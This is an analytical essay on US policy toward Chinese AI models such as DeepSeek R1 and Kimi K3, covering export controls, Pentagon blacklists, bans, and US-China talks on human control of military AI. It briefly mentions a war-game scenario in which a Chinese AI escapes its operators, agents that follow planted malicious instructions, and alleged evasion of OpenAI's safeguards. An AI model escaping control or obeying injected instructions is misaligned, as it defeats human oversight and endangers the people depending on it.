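The US government has responded to Chinese AI advances with export controls, blacklists, bans on Chinese AI on government computers and, more recently, talks with Beijing. Officials have been more cautious than many players in RAND's exercises, who wanted to sabotage a Chinese system within days of hearing about it. But the players faced a much harder problem, since no president is known to have faced a Chinese model that his advisers thought would decide the competition between the two countries.

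### DeepSeek's release

On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. It appeared to rival OpenAI's newest reasoning model at, by some estimates, 3 to 5 percent of the cost (Nolan, 2025, *Trump calls DeepSeek a 'wake-up call' for U.S. tech*). Investors, who had assumed that better AI would always need more and better chips, sold Nvidia's shares, and the company lost $600 billion in value in one day.

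DeepSeek's own figure of less than $6 million covered only computing time for the final training run of an earlier model, V3. It left out research, failed experiments and the price of the chips. The figure was easy to misread as the full cost, which was higher, though DeepSeek had still built a strong model cheaply.

Trump called DeepSeek's release a "wake-up call" for American industry and also "a positive", because American companies might find the same cheaper method. Senator John Cornyn thought the open model was "good news" for a similar reason, according to Bloomberg Government's *China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill*. Trump was describing a commercial rival that American companies could beat, but Rick Ledgett, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency, described an arm of the Chinese state. "China is in charge of this," he said in an interview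 for The Cipher Brief's *China’s DeepSeek Breakthrough and What It Means for National Security*, after the interviewer asked about China's "Sputnik moment".

The Pentagon's most immediate problem was that its own staff were using DeepSeek's chatbot. Employees had connected work computers to Chinese servers for at least two days before the agency that runs the department's networks began blocking the site on January 28, according to The Star's *Pentagon workers used DeepSeek’s chatbot for days before block* (2025). Some had downloaded earlier DeepSeek code months before, and security teams had not realized it came from China. The Navy told its members not to use DeepSeek. The Air Force had no specific rule, and the Army's existing guidance discouraged commanders from banning AI tools outright.

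Thousands of Pentagon personnel kept using DeepSeek through Ask Sage, an authorized platform that did not connect them to Chinese servers. Its founder is Nicolas Chaillan, the former Air Force official who said in 2021 that the AI contest with China was already over. Hosting a model in the United States keeps users' questions off Chinese servers but does not fix censorship or security flaws in the model itself.

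Pentagon officials treated DeepSeek mainly as a data security problem. In February, Senator Ted Budd (2025) wrote to the Pentagon's chief information officer about DeepSeek on work devices. The witnesses at a House subcommittee hearing on the company in April were three think-tank researchers and a computer scientist, none of them from the Pentagon (Hendrix and Lennett, 2025, *Transcript*).

### What Congress asked for

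The harshest official account came a week later, on April 16. The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China released it together, according to the committee's *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025). They called DeepSeek "a profound threat to our nation's security" and accused it of sending Americans' data to China, censoring its answers, copying American models and running on restricted American chips.

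The evidence for these charges varied. DeepSeek's own privacy policy confirmed that it stored data in China. Researchers had also found code on its login page that linked to China Mobile, a state-owned company, but the House Select Committee on China acknowledged that nobody had confirmed how much data went there. The charge of copying rested largely on claims by American AI companies, including OpenAI, which told the committee that DeepSeek employees had evaded the company's safeguards to extract its models' reasoning. OpenAI had a commercial interest in making this claim, but it also had account records that outsiders could not see.

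The committee used an outside estimate that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia chips: 10,000 A100s, 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s. All four types were restricted by the time the committee published, but Nvidia had at some point been free to sell all except the H100 to China. Only the H100s must have got around the rules, so DeepSeek could have bought the other 50,000 legally. That weakens the charge of smuggling and strengthens the committee's other complaint, that Nvidia kept designing chips to fall just inside the limits.

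The committee wanted tighter export controls, including on the H20 chip, and a ban on federal purchases of Chinese models. It treated DeepSeek as a warning that China could innovate quickly "despite U.S. efforts to stop them". A skeptic could see this as evidence that export controls don't work. DeepSeek's founder had complained in 2024 that the chip bans were his main difficulty, which gave the committee a reasonable reply. But if lawmakers add more controls whether the existing ones succeed or fail, Chinese progress can never count as evidence against the policy.

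The committee also warned that an enemy's weaponized AI "may prove to be a decisive advantage before a conflict starts", and it asked security agencies to prepare contingency plans for AGI. It suggested that they identify the researchers, data centers, energy projects and smuggling networks most important to China's progress. Export officials could use such a list to decide whose chips to block, and military planners could use it to choose targets, although the committee did not propose choosing targets.

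### What Washington did in the following year

The Commerce Department began requiring a license for H20 exports to China the same month, as Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek* (2025) noted. In July the administration reversed course and said it would allow the sales. The White House's AI Action Plan, released that summer, called for an evaluation of Chinese models. NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute, published one on September 30. Its testers found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost and security. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, took this as proof that "American AI dominates".

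Officials called the Chinese models "adversary AI" in that evaluation, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025). The label was more hostile than the evaluation's results. Three months later, the Pentagon's China report gave nearly the opposite impression. It described how Beijing had been catching up, according to DefenseScoop.

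In December Trump made two decisions that are hard to reconcile. On December 8 he said Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. The H200, which Chinese developers could use to build new AI models, is far more powerful than the H20 that the House committee had wanted to block. Ten days later he signed the annual defense act, in which Congress ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems.

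Supporters argued that the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and give American companies money for research. Beijing also had a strong bargaining position, since its threat to restrict rare earths, which American factories need, had helped produce a trade truce that autumn. Both explanations are compatible with wanting to stay ahead of China, but they do not fit easily with a belief that the first country to reach AGI will win permanently. An official who believed that would have little reason to sell China the means to reach it.

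Chinese military researchers want to use DeepSeek throughout command, communications and intelligence, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. They say the model makes advanced reasoning possible on weaker, Chinese-made processors. These military uses are mostly still plans, but they give American officials a better reason for concern than the chatbot's popularity did.

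### Was the reaction to Kimi K3 different?

Government testers took a week to assess the hacking skills of Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, whereas their evaluation of DeepSeek came eight months after R1's release. Officials could therefore check almost immediately the headlines that the US had lost its lead.

A month before K3 appeared, CNAS (2026) called for assessments of Chinese models within 72 hours of release, and for the government to judge each model by what it can do, not only by how far it trails the best models. That is a sensible standard for cyberattacks, because a hospital with old software may be just as vulnerable to the second-best model as to the best.

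They also cited a finding that AI agents built on DeepSeek were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. In the US debate, this counts as a danger to American users. It would also be a danger to Chinese commanders if they used such agents in their command systems, because an American hacker could try to plant malicious instructions.

The political language had changed less than the testing. Representative McCaul's call for a decisive lead, after that month's war game, resembled what lawmakers had said about R1. Accusations of copying had become more official. In January 2025 they came from OpenAI and from Trump's AI adviser, who claimed "substantial evidence", according to Semafor's *US raises DeepSeek security concerns* (2025). By July 2026 American AI companies were accusing their Chinese competitors more aggressively, according to Semafor's *Alibaba wins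 US lobbying reprieve*. In September the FBI and the National Security Agency made the accusation too.

Trump still received Xi at the White House ten weeks after K3's release. Two releases are too few to establish a trend, and K3 may have seemed less shocking partly because R1 had come first. But quick public testing probably helps, because it gives officials better information than headlines to react to.

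### Who controls each tool

| Tool | Who controls it | Tighter | Looser or disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Commerce Department; the Pentagon and others review licenses | H20 licenses, April 2025; chips in overseas data centers, November 2026 | H20 sales approved, July 2025; H200 sales approved, December 2025 |
| List of Chinese military companies | Pentagon | Tencent, 2025; Alibaba and Baidu, June 2026 | February 2026 list withdrawn; court orders on lobbying |
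| Bans on Chinese models | Each agency, or Congress by law | Navy and Pentagon blocks, January 2025; defense act, December 2025 | The act does not cover civilian agencies |
| Action against copying | AI companies, with help from the FBI and intelligence agencies | Joint warning, September 2026 | Companies have to detect the copying first |

**Export controls** do the most to slow China down. The Pentagon helps shape them through a small office, the Defense Technology Security Administration. The House committee wanted to make the office's director a Senate-confirmed official equal in rank to an under secretary, so that security would be given more weight relative to sales.

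On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department tightened the controls again. Companies now need a license to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because Chinese firms had been able to use them through data centers abroad, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Nineteen months earlier, the House committee had asked for limits on remote access and closer checks on Singapore. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, which may leave a gap if they rent those chips to Chinese customers.

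The rule took effect on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Trump had reportedly put off tougher limits, and when reporters asked about divisions in his administration, he said, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent is the main public voice for the AI talks, but he had also complained that the Commerce Department was too slow to restrict certain Nvidia chips. Trump suggested that Nvidia might sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

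Diplomacy can affect the Pentagon's decisions about its list of Chinese military companies. In February 2026, officials posted a new version that named Alibaba and Baidu, then withdrew it minutes later, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD of aiding China’s military*. The Pentagon said it had taken the list down to review it. The Hindustan Times' *U.S. Expands List of Chinese Tech Companies it Says Assists Beijing’s Military* noted that the withdrawal came before Trump's May visit to Beijing.

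The February listing of Alibaba and Baidu did not stand, but both companies have been listed since June 8, when the Pentagon published a final version. If the White House delayed the list for the summit, the delay did not soften it, since the June version restored two memory chip makers that the February version had dropped.

The Pentagon listed Alibaba and Baidu because they are affiliated with China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, according to WKYU's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD as aiding Chinese* (2026). That affiliation is weak evidence of military work, because the ministry oversees technology and industry nationwide. Both companies deny the charge. The list has grown from about 130 entries to 188, and a listing reveals less about any one company when the list includes many ordinary ones.

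A listed company can still do business in the United States, but it cannot sell to the Pentagon. From 2027, the Pentagon also faces limits on buying a listed company's products through third parties. Congress also barred the Pentagon from contracting with any firm whose lobbyists also work for a listed company. All of Alibaba's more than two dozen registered lobbyists then withdrew, according to Engadget's *Alibaba gets a reprieve from US Chinese military ban*. A federal judge temporarily suspended that rule for Alibaba in July and granted a preliminary injunction on October 26. The company remains on the list and is still suing to be removed, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*.

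So a Chinese company can challenge American coercion in an American court and win part of its case. A government that treated AI companies as military targets would be unlikely to allow such a challenge.

**Bans and anti-copying measures** are mostly defensive. A ban keeps a Chinese model away from government data, and a company that closes a suspicious account protects its own product. Neither does much to stop a Chinese developer from training a better model, though losing access to American models would slow copying.

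The government has also acted against an American AI company. In early 2026 Hegseth said he was directing the Pentagon to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation usually meant for foreign adversaries. Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was not placing similar restrictions on Anthropic's Chinese rivals. The Pentagon evidently cared about controlling its own suppliers as well as competing with China.

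### The talks, from Lima to Shenzhen

Presidents Biden and Xi made the first joint commitment in Lima in November 2024, when they publicly affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not agree to any inspections, and neither side can easily examine the other's command software, but the commitment gave later negotiators a starting point.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and asked their officials to continue. Those officials met again in September during trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive", which is standard diplomatic language and reveals little. Days later, the two presidents agreed at the White House on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Stan's *US and China agree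 a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) says the dialogue's next exchange was due by November.

On November 10 Bessent said he wanted the United States and China to use the dialogue to share methods for testing advanced models before release, keep humans in command of the technology, and alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems.

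An incident channel could be very useful in a crisis like the one in RAND's Cyber Surprise exercise, where a Chinese AI might have escaped its operators. Beijing could use the channel to tell Washington that the AI had escaped, which would give Washington a reason to wait. The channel would work only if Chinese officials answered and Americans believed them. In February 2023, China's defense minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

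Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). China's state news agency gave a looser version, in which Xi called for joint work to keep AI under human control. It is unclear whether the two governments count this meeting as the exchange due by November, or whether the incident channel is working yet.

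If Bessent described the agreement accurately, it covers much more than the Lima statement did, but it is also vaguer. A human who approves a list of targets in the morning is "involved" in an attack that drones carry out that night. The word "major" could exclude only automatic missile defenses, or almost everything short of war. The agreement also would not rule out a preventive attack on an AI project, because a human, the president, would make the decision.

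In the talks, the two governments are trying to make the AI race less accident-prone while they continue it, not to limit how powerful AI becomes. On the day he met Xi, Trump told other leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The talks could still lower the risk of war, because several of the most dangerous scenarios begin with one side misjudging what the other has done.

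### Where the military fits in

The Pentagon seems to have played only a small public role in the AI talks, which Bessent and other economic officials have led. Its contacts with the Chinese military have run separately. Hegseth met China's defense minister, Dong Jun, in Malaysia in the autumn of 2025 and said they had agreed to set up military channels to calm any problems. The 2026 National Defense Strategy promised more such contacts. Military talks were still going on when the presidents met in September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but neither government appears to have announced that those talks cover AI.

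Economic officials can negotiate a promise about human control, but military commanders would have to carry it out. Commanders would also be among the first to interpret a strange cyberattack or a drone that crossed a boundary. A warning sent through an incident channel between finance ministries might reach them too slowly unless someone has already arranged how to pass it on.

### How much does this restraint prove?

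The United States is not publicly known to have used force against a Chinese AI project, but even a fairly aggressive government might have held back in these cases. Anyone could download R1 and K3, and tests soon showed that they trailed American models. An official willing to bomb a data center to stop a decisive Chinese weapon would still have had no reason to bomb one over a low-cost chatbot.

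The administration's concessions are more informative. Since the autumn of 2025 it has held back planned penalties on Chinese companies and scaled back efforts to investigate China-linked hackers, according to the Hindustan Times. The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that at the November summit the two sides were still observing a trade truce that runs until January 10, 2027. Officials who talked about winning a race were willing to give up some of their advantage for calmer trade, perhaps because they felt comfortably ahead. If so, a Chinese lead could make them less flexible.

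Covert action is the largest gap in the record. Even if DeepSeek discovered that someone had sabotaged a training run, it would have commercial reasons to keep quiet. An early version of the Stuxnet worm used against Iran was in circulation by late 2007, but security researchers did not identify the worm until 2010. DeepSeek released R1 less than two years ago, so any sabotage since then might not have come to light yet.
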